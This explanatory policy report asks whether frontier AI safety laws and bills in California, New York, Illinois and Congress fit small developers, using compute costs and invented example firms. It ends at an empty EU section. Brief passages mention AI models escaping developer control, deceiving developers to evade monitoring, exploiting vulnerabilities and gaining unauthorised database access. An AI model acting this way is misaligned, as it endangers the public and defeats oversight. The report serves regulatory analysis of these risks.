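# Do frontier AI safety rules assume that developers are large organisations?

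## What frontier safety rules ask for, and three ways they can assume a large developer

Frontier AI safety rules are laws, bills and voluntary agreements that aim to reduce the chance that the most capable AI models contribute to a catastrophe. Since September 2025, California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws, and the European Union's AI Act imposes similar duties. The rules grew largely out of procedures that a handful of very large companies had written for themselves, and the American laws apply their heavier duties only to such companies. The rules are a poor fit for a very small team with an equally capable model, though how poor depends on what they require.

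### Training, compute and catastrophic risk

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how an input such as a question becomes an output such as an answer. During training, a computer runs the model on a vast body of text and other data, measures the error in its predictions, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce that error, and repeats the cycle many times. Developers then usually train the model further, by fine-tuning (more training on a smaller, chosen set of examples) or by reinforcement learning (training in which the model's attempts are scored and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely).

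A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, measured in FLOP. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) treats a general-purpose model as a frontier model once that total passes 10^26. A chip performing a million billion operations a second would take about 3,200 years to get there, and ten thousand such chips would take about four months. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the original training run plus any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change that the developer applies to an earlier model. Lawmakers use compute as a stand-in for capability because more of it has generally produced more capable models. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call such thresholds often imperfect but necessary.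 Training compute does not measure how many people worked on the model or how much money they earn.

The harms at issue are rare and very large. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

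When legislators first drafted such definitions, the harms were mostly hypothetical. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, notes that models have since found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. These incidents fall far short of fifty deaths, but they draw on the same abilities. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" for lawmakers, who may entrench ineffective rules if they act early and leave society exposed if they wait. California responded by letting the companies, which hold most of the technical expertise, design their own safeguards and publish evidence about them, while public bodies check the claims. This approach regulates procedures inside an organisation, so much depends on what kind of organisation the developer is.

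### The usual duties

*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS, compares nine sets of rules, all of which require developers to write and publish a safety framework and to assess and reduce risks. Nearly all also require security measures, and most require incident reports and whistleblower protection. Legislators have disagreed most about independent audits.

A safety framework is a developer's written procedure for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from its models. SB 53 requires large frontier developers, a legal category that depends on annual revenue, to publish a framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. The framework must explain how the developer decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what precautions then apply, how it reviews those precautions before release, how it uses outside assessors, and what internal governance ensures all this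 happens. The statute lets each developer choose its own acceptable level of risk, but the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if the developer breaks its own framework. The developer may change the framework, but it must publish and justify any material change within thirty days.

The transparency report is a public document published with a new model. SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a basic version that gives a website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarise its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular confidential summaries of the risks from models that it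 uses only internally.

Developers report incidents to a public authority. SB 53 covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and loss of control that kills or injures someone. It also covers a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk, even if nobody is harmed. The developer has 15 days from discovery to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. According to CSIS, the deadline is 72 hours in New York and two to fifteen days, depending on the kind of harm, under the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act.

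Protecting model weights means keeping the trained numbers out of the wrong hands. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it, and without whatever controls the developer placed around it. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to describe, in its safety framework, how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by outsiders or its own staff. The law prescribes no particular security standard. The provision also leaves room for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because it covers only unreleased weights.

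SB 53 bars every frontier developer from punishing employees responsible for safety risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public, or a breach of the law, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable superior. It also bars developers from using contracts to prevent such reports. Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and pass reports to officers and directors each quarter. New York's legislators removed whistleblower protection from their own law before it was final, which CSIS regards as a missed opportunity.

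An independent audit is a check by an outside body of whether a developer follows its framework, or whether the framework is adequate. It differs from a third-party evaluation, in which outside experts test the model itself. Illinois is the first state to require audits, and large frontier developers must undergo one every year. The Illinois Senate Democrats said before the bill passed that the audits would assess compliance with the law and that companies would publish redacted versions. California requires a large developer to explain how it uses third parties, but does not require it to hire any.

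### How the duties became law

The first round of rules was a set of voluntary commitments to the White House. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to test their models internally and externally and to invest in security, according to the law firm Akin's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023). Later that year President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since rescinded, introduced the compute threshold that most state bills still use. In May 2024 leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include publishing a safety framework. The following month the EU enacted its AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, manage their risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

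California's first attempt, Senate Bill 1047, went much further. It would have required safety protocols before training began, the ability to shut a model down completely, yearly audits, and incident reports within 72 hours, and it would have set fines that rose with the cost of compute. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *California's SB 53*, lists these among the provisions that the legislature later dropped. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialised ones could, he wrote, prove "equally or even more dangerous". He was referring to small models rather than small developers, although a small team can afford to build a cheap model. He then commissioned the expert report by Bommasani and colleagues, whose recommendations became the basis for SB 53.

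Three state laws followed:

- California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, the date the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) gave at the time.
- New York's RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and in March 2026 signed amendments that aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027.
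- Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, note that it goes a significant step beyond the other two by requiring yearly audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. The law firm Latham & Watkins puts its start at 1 January 2027, with the audit duty following a year later.

Congress has passed nothing comparable. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine a new model for up to thirty days before its launch (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with the White House on internal controls, independent audits and an independent board-level committee to review progress. Duball found no enforcement mechanism in the agreement (*White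 House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Three bills now before Congress would replace these promises with a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

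A company that already has independent directors on its board can easily promise a committee of them, but few six-person teams have such a board.

### Scope, feasibility and effect

In the findings that open SB 53, the California legislature said it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and conceded that smaller companies' models might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and warrant new legislation. The first finding treats small companies as behind the frontier and does not address a company that is both small and at the frontier. For such a company, the question of whether the rules assume a large developer splits into three questions.

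Scope is whether a rule applies to a small team at all, which can be determined from the legal text. Each duty has a trigger, a measured quantity such as compute or revenue that determines whether the duty applies. A trigger that rises with the size of a business will exempt a small one, however capable its model is. Feasibility is whether the team has the people, money and time to do what the rule requires. Effect is whether compliance reduces risk, and it is harder to judge. Most of these duties reduce risk through some mechanism, such as having one person check another's decision or having an outsider compare what a company did with what it promised. A small team may be able to comply to the letter but lack what the mechanism needs to work.

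A hypothetical company of six people can serve as an example for the whistleblower channel. It has trained a model above California's compute threshold on chips that an investor paid for, and it has almost no revenue. Two of the six founded and run the company, and two others are employees who work on safety.

SB 53 requires only large frontier developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, and this company earns too little to count as large. It could still easily set one up, since a web form that discards the sender's name, a monthly reply and a quarterly note to the founders would take perhaps a day to arrange. But the channel would do almost nothing. Only two people are in a position to report a safety problem, so the founders can guess who wrote any report, and the details will usually confirm it. SB 53 also requires that a complaint be withheld from any officer or director it accuses.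 If the two founders are the only officers and directors and the complaint concerns them both, nobody can receive it.

The ban on retaliation applies to every frontier developer, including the company of six, and complying takes little more than a written notice to two people and some care over contracts. It also keeps some of its force in so small a company because it does not depend on secrecy. An employee can go straight to the Attorney General. If the company then dismisses her and she shows that her report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. But she has to be willing to sue a company where everyone knows who she is. The ban would protect nobody if all six were partners in the business and none were employees.

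An audit poses the opposite problem to the anonymous channel. A six-person company would struggle to pay for an audit and produce the records it needs, but the auditor would still be an outsider, however small the company is.

A legislator who noticed only the gap in scope might extend the anonymous reporting channel to every frontier developer. The six-person company would comply within a day, but its two safety staff would be no better able to raise concerns.

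## What counts as a small developer: staff, money, compute and capability

The six-person company in the whistleblower example has almost no revenue, yet it trained a model above California's compute threshold. Whether a rule should treat it as a "small developer" depends on whether the drafter measures size by staff, by the money a developer has or spends, by the compute it uses for training, or by the capability of the resulting model. The largest companies are large by all four measures, but the start-ups that trained large models in 2026 often were not.

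### Four measures

A small team, from here on, means a developer with fewer than about 50 staff, however much money or compute it has. Headcount is easy to state, but it leaves out people at other companies who work on the model. When the American start-up Reflection AI trained its first open-weight model, Beam, its cloud provider repaired many of the machines that failed and outside vendors supplied training tasks, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Staff of Arcee AI, Prime Intellect and DatologyAI wrote *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) together, so Arcee's own headcount understates how many people worked on its model.

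Money can mean what a developer earns, what it has raised from investors, or what it spends. For a start-up, these can differ by billions. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, had no product, no revenue and a valuation of $32 billion in July 2026, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). A valuation is the price investors put on a whole company, so it is a poor guide to the cash the company can spend. Revenue is the figure a young developer is most likely to lack, and it is the one SB 53 uses.

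Few developers publish their training compute, but outsiders can estimate it. Processing one token (a word or part of a word) during training takes about six operations for every parameter the model uses on that token: two to make the prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. This gives a rough formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

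The word "active" matters because many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a small part of the network. Beam has 501 billion parameters and uses 23.4 billion of them for each token. Reflection trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3×10^24 operations, a thirtieth of California's threshold.

That estimate covers only pretraining, the first pass through text and code. Reflection then ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips for four weeks, or about 7 million chip-hours, compared with 3.2 million for pretraining. Around 80% of the hardware used for reinforcement learning ran the model to produce attempts at tasks, and the rest adjusted the weights. A developer's compute total therefore depends a good deal on whether a rule counts the operations used to produce attempts.

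Capability is what a model can do, which testers estimate by setting it tasks. Some tests are general, and the testing company Artificial Analysis combines several of them into a single index. Dangerous-capability tests are narrower and check whether a model can give real help with, for example, a biological weapon or a cyberattack. A model with a middling score on general tests may still score high on these. Reflection's model Beam came 11th of the 12 open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index, according to FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts about AI companies. Reflection also makes Laser, a tool that probes computer systems for weaknesses without human direction, and gives access to it only to approved commercial partners. Beam's rank on the index is a poor guide to how well Laser can hack.

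### What 10^26 operations cost

If each chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second, a bit under half the speed of the chip in the earlier illustration, reaching 10^26 operations takes 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $140 million.

Reflection's figures can be used to check the assumed speed. It trained Beam on Nvidia's GB300 chips, each with a peak speed of 2,250 trillion operations a second. No chip in a large cluster sustains its peak, because it spends much of its time exchanging data with other chips. Once the run had settled, Beam's chips did useful work at 21% of peak. The average over all executed steps was 18%, because each restart began with a slow warm-up. That is 4.1 to 4.7×10^14 operations a second per chip, close to the assumed figure.

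The job also had to recover from interruptions 103 times in 21.9 days, and a typical restart took roughly an hour in all. Only 77% of the elapsed time went into steps that survived into the final model, though the shortfall includes 1.7 days when Reflection used the cluster for something else. Multiplying 18% of peak by 77% leaves about 3.1×10^14 useful operations per second per chip, and at that rate 10^26 operations take about 89 million chip-hours. Engineers who already had Reflection's fixes could do better, since the surviving share rose to 92% in the last stretch of the run. That share would bring the total down to around 74 million chip-hours.

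The price is harder to pin down. Two dollars an hour is the rate that the Chinese company DeepSeek assumed in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), for an older Nvidia chip. Newer chips generally rent for more, and the rate varies with the length of the contract, so a range is safer than a point:

| Useful operations per chip per second | Chip-hours for 10^26 | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost at $3 | Cost at $4 |
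|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×10^14 (round assumption) | 69 million | $139 million | $208 million | $278 million |
| 3.1×10^14 (Beam's pretraining) | 89 million | $178 million | $267 million | $356 million |

A developer that wanted to finish in 100 days at Beam's pace would need about 37,000 chips, six times as many as Reflection used for pretraining.

These sums cover only one successful run. DeepSeek priced the final run of its V3 model at about $5.6 million and said this excluded earlier research and experiments. Arcee's spending suggests how large such excluded costs can be. The company trained the base version of its Trinity Large model on 2,048 chips for 33 days, and the project cost about $20 million, according to The Decoder. That is over $12 per chip-hour, several times the rental price, so most of the money presumably went on other things, such as salaries, data, smaller models and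 trial runs.

A team that has passed 10^26 has therefore probably spent several hundred million dollars, or someone has spent it on the team's behalf. The calculation sets a minimum on money but not on staff, at least until chips become much cheaper or an investor supplies them. The second exception may matter for the rules because, if an investor buys the computing time directly, as in the six-person example, the developer's own accounts may show very little spending.

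### Real developers in 2026

SSI is the clearest case of a company with few people and a great deal of money. *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, August 2026) put its staff at over 50 and its total funding at $7 billion, and FutureSearch (2026) gave a headcount of roughly 50 as of the middle of the year. That is about $140 million per employee, the same as the lowest cost in the table for a 10^26 run. Globes also reported that Nvidia was investing about $5 billion and would probably get it back through chip sales, though neither company has disclosed the sum. SSI said in July that the investment would let it increase its compute tenfold within a year, and its co-founder Daniel Levy described the approach as a "small, cracked team" with a big computer.

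Outsiders do not know how close SSI is to the frontier. It had released no model by late August, when one of its investors said the first was days away. It has not published its training compute either, so outsiders can apply only two of the four measures, staff and money.

Thinking Machines, which the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati founded in 2025, has about four times as many staff as SSI but has raised less than a third as much money. The Next Web (2026) counted around 200 employees in July and reported that the company had raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion and that a larger round had stalled. An exemption for firms with fewer than 100 staff would therefore cover SSI but not Thinking Machines, while one for firms that had raised under $3 billion would do the reverse.

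Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. It has 41 billion active parameters and was trained on 45 trillion tokens, according to Willison's *Inkling* (2026). The formula gives 1.1×10^25 operations, about a ninth of the threshold. The company took about nine months to build the model, and in the last phase of training it used data from existing open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). This is a form of distillation, training a model on the outputs of another, and it lets a developer reach a given ability with less compute of its own. Thinking Machines did not set out to match OpenAI or Anthropic on benchmarks. It sells Tinker, a service on which customers adapt models to their own purposes, and it released a second-generation model, Inkling 2 Small, on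 5 November (Sacra describes both products).

Reflection AI shows that a large budget does not guarantee a strong model. FutureSearch reports that Reflection has raised about $4.6 billion and that its staff grew from roughly 60 in autumn 2025 to around 230 in July 2026. It rents computing power on a SpaceX campus for about $150 million a month, under a lease that either side can end with 90 days' notice. Reflection lists a CNBC report that the SpaceX deal could be worth up to $6.3 billion, and The Next Web's *Reflection signs a $1bn AI compute deal with Nebius* (2026) describes another agreement that runs through 2029. The most expensive training run in the table would cost about as much as ten weeks of the SpaceX rent. Reflection could evidently afford to pass 10^26 operations, but Beam's pretraining used a small fraction of that.

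Reflection's engineers describe Beam as having frontier-level reasoning at a third to a quarter of the running cost of many comparable models. Beam ranks near the bottom of the Artificial Analysis list, which counts against the claim of frontier-level reasoning. However, the list does not put running cost and ability on the same scale, and it is less surprising for a model with 23 billion active parameters to trail larger ones. FutureSearch's median forecast has Reflection reaching the frontier in June 2034, about four years after SSI. That is one forecaster's judgement, and SSI had published no model to judge.

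Reflection's expected revenue matters more for the law. The same forecaster expects its sales rate to be $35 million a year at the end of 2027, with a range from $1 million to $350 million. A year of sales at the middle estimate would cover about a week of the SpaceX rent.

Arcee is small in both staff and money. TechCrunch put its headcount at 30 in January 2026, and it spent $20 million on Trinity Large, about half of the venture capital it had raised. The model has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. With 17 trillion training tokens, the formula gives about 1.3×10^24 operations, about one seventy-fifth of the threshold. Arcee's chief technology officer called Trinity Large, on many measures, the strongest open model from outside China. Excluding Chinese models weakens that claim considerably, because they dominate the open-weight field. Trinity Large also did well on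 tests of agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps.

DeepSeek and Moonshot are the reason for that concession. By the formula, DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3×10^24 operations in 2024, nearly the same as Beam. DeepSeek reported results comparable to the best closed models of its day, while Beam, two years later, ranked close to last on a list of open models. A fixed amount of compute is enough to train a model near the frontier only for a while. Thinking Machines used training data from Moonshot's Kimi models, and in early December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on an Artificial Analysis index, as Sebastian Raschka noted in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Anyone can download models like these, so a team with Arcee's resources can now start from a far stronger model than it could afford to train.

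### How many people AI agents replace

These headcounts may soon be a weaker guide to what a company can do, since AI agents increasingly do work that engineers used to do. The evaluation organisation METR measures this with a time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of mostly software tasks. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them.

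In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR also used internal data from Anthropic to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with research. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

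If agents do a growing share of research and engineering, a team of fifteen could soon do what once took a hundred. This is the best reason to expect small teams near the frontier, and the METR results partly support it. The 27-hour figure is the task length at which the model fails half the time, measured on tasks with answers that a computer can check. When a program can catch the failures, a small team can run the agent again. But when nobody has specified the task, or the answer is a matter of judgement, someone on the team has to tell the good attempts from the bad ones, and a small team has few people to do this.

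The Anthropic result also comes from a large company with unreleased models and plenty of compute for experiments. A small team can rent the public models, but agents propose more experiments than a team on a tight budget can run. Agents also cost money to use, so a developer that replaces engineers with them would count as smaller under a rule that measures staff but larger under one that measures spending.

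Large training runs can still need staff when software handles most failures. In Beam's reinforcement-learning stage, Reflection's systems fixed 89 of 99 recorded failures automatically, and staff restored service by hand in two cases where automatic recovery failed. Much of the automation was ordinary software that monitored the machines and restarted jobs. Reflection still kept engineers on call in shifts, with structured handovers and a shared log of failures. Keeping one person on duty day and night for four weeks takes more than four people working 40 hours a week. A team of fifteen could do this, but it would occupy more than a quarter of the team.

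Hiring so far supports this. Reflection nearly quadrupled its staff in a year when agents improved quickly. It may have had other reasons, such as preparing to sell to governments, and one company's choices are weak evidence about what others need. But of the companies described above, none with about 50 people or fewer has published a model trained with close to 10^26 operations. SSI may be the first, if its tenfold expansion goes to plan.

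### Four invented developers

The real companies are changing quickly and publish only some of the figures that matter, which makes them awkward for testing a legal rule. Four invented developers, with fixed figures, will serve from here on:

| Developer | Staff | Money | Training compute | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | $2 billion spent in three years, no sales | 3×10^26 | At or near the frontier |
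| B | 15 | $90 million | 4×10^25 | Matches frontier models on dangerous-capability tests |
| C | 6 | $3 million | Adapts an existing open-weight model | Close to that of the model it starts from, or better on one kind of task |
| D | 4,000 | $20 billion yearly revenue, $15 billion spent on AI in three years | 10^27 | At the frontier |

D is the kind of company whose procedures became the model for the laws. At Beam's efficiency, D's largest run would cost $1.8 billion to $3.6 billion, at $2 to $4 per chip-hour. That leaves most of its $15 billion for research, staff and smaller runs.

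A resembles SSI with a finished model. Its training run would cost between about $530 million and $1.1 billion, so $2 billion over three years is enough to cover it, along with experiments and some very high salaries. A has a hundredth of D's staff and no sales, but almost a third of D's compute.

B is the hardest to build. Its run needs about 36 million chip-hours at Beam's efficiency, or $71 million at $2 an hour and $142 million at $4. B can exist only if it rents cheaply or trains more efficiently than Reflection did. It would also have to get more from its compute than its larger rivals do, by training on a stronger model's outputs and concentrating on a few kinds of task. No company described above has done this. But Arcee trained a 400-billion-parameter model for less than a quarter of B's budget, and because the time horizon doubles every few months, a team like B becomes more likely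 each year.

C has as many people as the company in the whistleblower example but far less money, and it trains no models from scratch. If it spent all of its $3 million renting chips at $2 an hour, it would get 1.5 million chip-hours, enough for under 2% of 10^26 operations at Beam's pace. That is plenty for fine-tuning. Another developer paid for most of the compute used to train C's model, which C downloaded for free.

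## Which developers the laws and bills cover

The American laws and bills start with training compute, then use money to separate developers with light duties from those with heavy ones. None of them uses headcount. The EU's AI Act uses staff numbers only to soften how some duties apply. Its compute threshold is a tenth of the American one.

### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a 40-person laboratory that developer D owned would count as large. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy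 and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, the first definition covers a developer that has used that much compute or intends to. The law would cover developer A from the day it started its big run, but not developer B, which never planned to use more than 4×10^25 operations.

Developers in the lower tier must publish a basic transparency report, report incidents and treat whistleblowers fairly. The transparency report is required only when the developer deploys the model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. If A kept its model in-house and used it for research, it would not have to publish anything or send California the summaries of internal risks that large developers must send. The state would learn about the model only if something went wrong that was serious enough to count as an incident.

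The lower tier is also exempt from the law's main sanction. The civil penalty applies to large frontier developers, as the law firm ZwillGen noted in *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025). If A released its model without a transparency report, the Attorney General could not use that provision to fine it, though an employee whom A punished for speaking up could still sue.

To meet opponents' concerns, the bill's supporters narrowed earlier drafts. They removed foundation models below the compute threshold, such as B's, raised the revenue threshold for the large tier from $100 million to $500 million, and dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030. The top of FutureSearch's range for Reflection AI's sales at the end of 2027 is $350 million a year. At that level, Reflection would have been in the large tier under the earlier threshold if it had trained a big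 enough model, but would fall in the small tier now.

Another late change removed the Attorney General's power to adjust who counts as a covered developer. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes to the legislature. Only a new law can raise or lower the thresholds.

As the legislature passed it in 2025, New York's RAISE Act applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute, and it had no revenue test. The Future of Privacy Forum pointed out at the time that this could cover a different group of companies from California's law. A belongs to that group. Its training run cost at least $530 million, so it would have had to comply with the whole act, including a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The act would not have covered B, which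 has only $90 million in total.

New York's amendments of March 2026 replaced the spending test with California's two tiers. Revenue now matters only for the upper tier, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the state laws with a federal draft. With the same model and budget, A now has only the light duties, whereas the first version gave it the same duties as a company with 4,000 staff and $20 billion of revenue. New York remains stricter than California on the deadline for incident reports and on penalties, which can reach $3 million for repeat violations.

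Illinois's SB 315 follows the same pattern. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes the transparency provisions of the three state laws as substantially identical. SB 315's yearly audit applies only to large frontier developers. New York and Illinois also require those developers to keep the state informed about who owns them. A start-up backed by a few investors would not have to file this information, although outsiders know least about the ownership of such companies.

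### The federal proposals

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026) presented it as a request for comments before a formal bill. The draft's upper tier resembled California's, beginning at $500 million of revenue in the previous calendar year, according to a news report on ArcaMax. But the draft also set a revenue minimum for the lower tier, so a company needed gross revenue of more than $50 million to be a frontier developer at all.

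The same draft would have stopped states, for three years, from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum expected this to affect the three state frontier laws most. With no sales, A would have had no federal duties as a frontier developer, and the pre-emption clause would probably have removed its state duties as well. A company could have trained a model on 3×10^26 operations without having to produce a transparency report or an incident report. It is not entirely clear how far the clause reached. Bullock notes that no existing pre-emption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would have had no firm precedent, and the draft spared state laws on what happens after a model is deployed.

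A separate section on whistleblowers would have given A's staff little help. It protected employees who reported violations of federal AI law. Bullock objected that dangerous work can be legal, and he wanted protection for people who report a serious danger whether or not it breaks a rule. His objection applies especially to A, which would have had very few federal AI rules to break.

On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with Trahan among the original cosponsors. It turned one part of the June draft into a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The sponsors kept the $50 million figure but moved it up a tier. The text of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets up three levels, each of which carries the duties of those below it:

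| Tier | Who is in it | Duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency report; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million **and** at least $1 billion of AI spending over 36 months | Safety framework; yearly audit of compliance with it; registration; regular summaries of risks from internal use |
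| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion **and** at least $10 billion of AI spending over 36 months | A licensed outside body assesses whether the safeguards are adequate, at least every six months |

Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes a statement by Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, saying the bill recognised that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way". The article calls the system risk-based and says its requirements vary with the size of the developer. In the bill's text, compute determines who is in the bottom tier, which reflects risk so far as compute measures it, and money determines everything above that.

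A developer must meet both the spending and revenue tests to be in the large tier. Company A has spent $2 billion in three years, double the spending threshold, but falls outside the tier because it has sold nothing. A bank with $30 billion of revenue that trained a single model using 10^26 operations for $300 million would also fall outside it, because it had spent too little, although California would treat it as large.

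The bill measures both amounts over the preceding 36 months and checks them on the first day of every month. California's test is slower because it looks at the last full calendar year. If A launched a product in January and took in $60 million by the end of June, it would enter the federal large tier on 1 July and have 90 days to publish a framework, hire an auditor and register. In California, a developer that first passed $500 million in March would not count as large until the following January, when its model might already have been on sale for a year.

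A will probably leave the bottom tier if it plans to sell anything, because $50 million in three years is not much revenue for a company with a frontier model. It could reach the large tier even without sales, because the bill does not define gross revenue and a regulator could count interest. If A raised its $2 billion at the outset and spent it evenly over the three years, it would have held about $1 billion on average and earned about $120 million at 4% interest. Congress presumably did not intend interest on a start-up's cash to determine whether it needs a safety framework, but the text does not settle this.

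The spending test counts what the developer and its affiliates have "paid or incurred" on AI development, training, security and evaluation, however they account for it. An investor who buys the chips and lets the developer use them is an affiliate only if it controls the company, so the compute behind the six-person start-up might not count. The gap is wider if the definition of affiliate is read literally, because it mentions only control through an intermediary and so leaves out a parent company that owns the developer directly. This is surely a drafting error.

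On paper, developers in the bottom tier must include more in their transparency reports than California requires. Every frontier developer must report the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under its safety framework, and their results, but developers in this tier need not have a framework. A developer without one could satisfy those items by reporting that it had made no such assessments, and add the model's release date and a list of supported languages.

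The July bill's penalties would apply to A, unlike California's. Any frontier developer that breaks the reporting rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes orders that can cover development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the developer can request a quick hearing where the Secretary must justify the decision. Violating an order could bring a penalty of up to $10 million a day. This power has no revenue test, so it is the only strong measure in the bill that a company like A could not avoid by having no customers.

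The power would not extend to B, whose model falls below 10^26 operations. The summary also describes the power as the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. B's model is not a frontier model under the bill, so that restriction on officials would not protect B, and they would have to rely on whatever older laws they could find. Bullock recounts that in June 2026 the Commerce Department improvised by using export-control law to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it.

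The new regulator could not bring B under the bill either. The bill creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who may "increase" the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but may not lower them. This limit is hard to reconcile with the bill's instructions for setting the thresholds. The Under Secretary must set each one at the level that best covers the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leaves out the others, taking into account advances in the efficiency of algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms let a developer reach a given ability with less compute, which is an argument for lowering the compute threshold. Every two years the Under Secretary would review the thresholds and decide whether an increase is warranted. If a review found that teams like B presented catastrophic risk, only Congress could lower the thresholds to cover them.

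Trahan has since released a revised version. Hashim and colleagues reported on 4 December 2026 that it does not override stronger state laws, whereas the July bill would have barred states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. Obernolte, who led the July bill, has not formally joined the new one, though Trahan says they are still talking. The revised bill still relies on licensed outside bodies to assess developers and still sets no binding federal safety standards, which makes it less prescriptive than its two rivals, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. Hashim and colleagues mention no change to the size tiers. If the tiers are unchanged, the main consequence for A is that its state duties would continue alongside the federal ones, so one incident could require reports to the federal government within 72 hours and to California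 within 15 days.

### The EU AI Act

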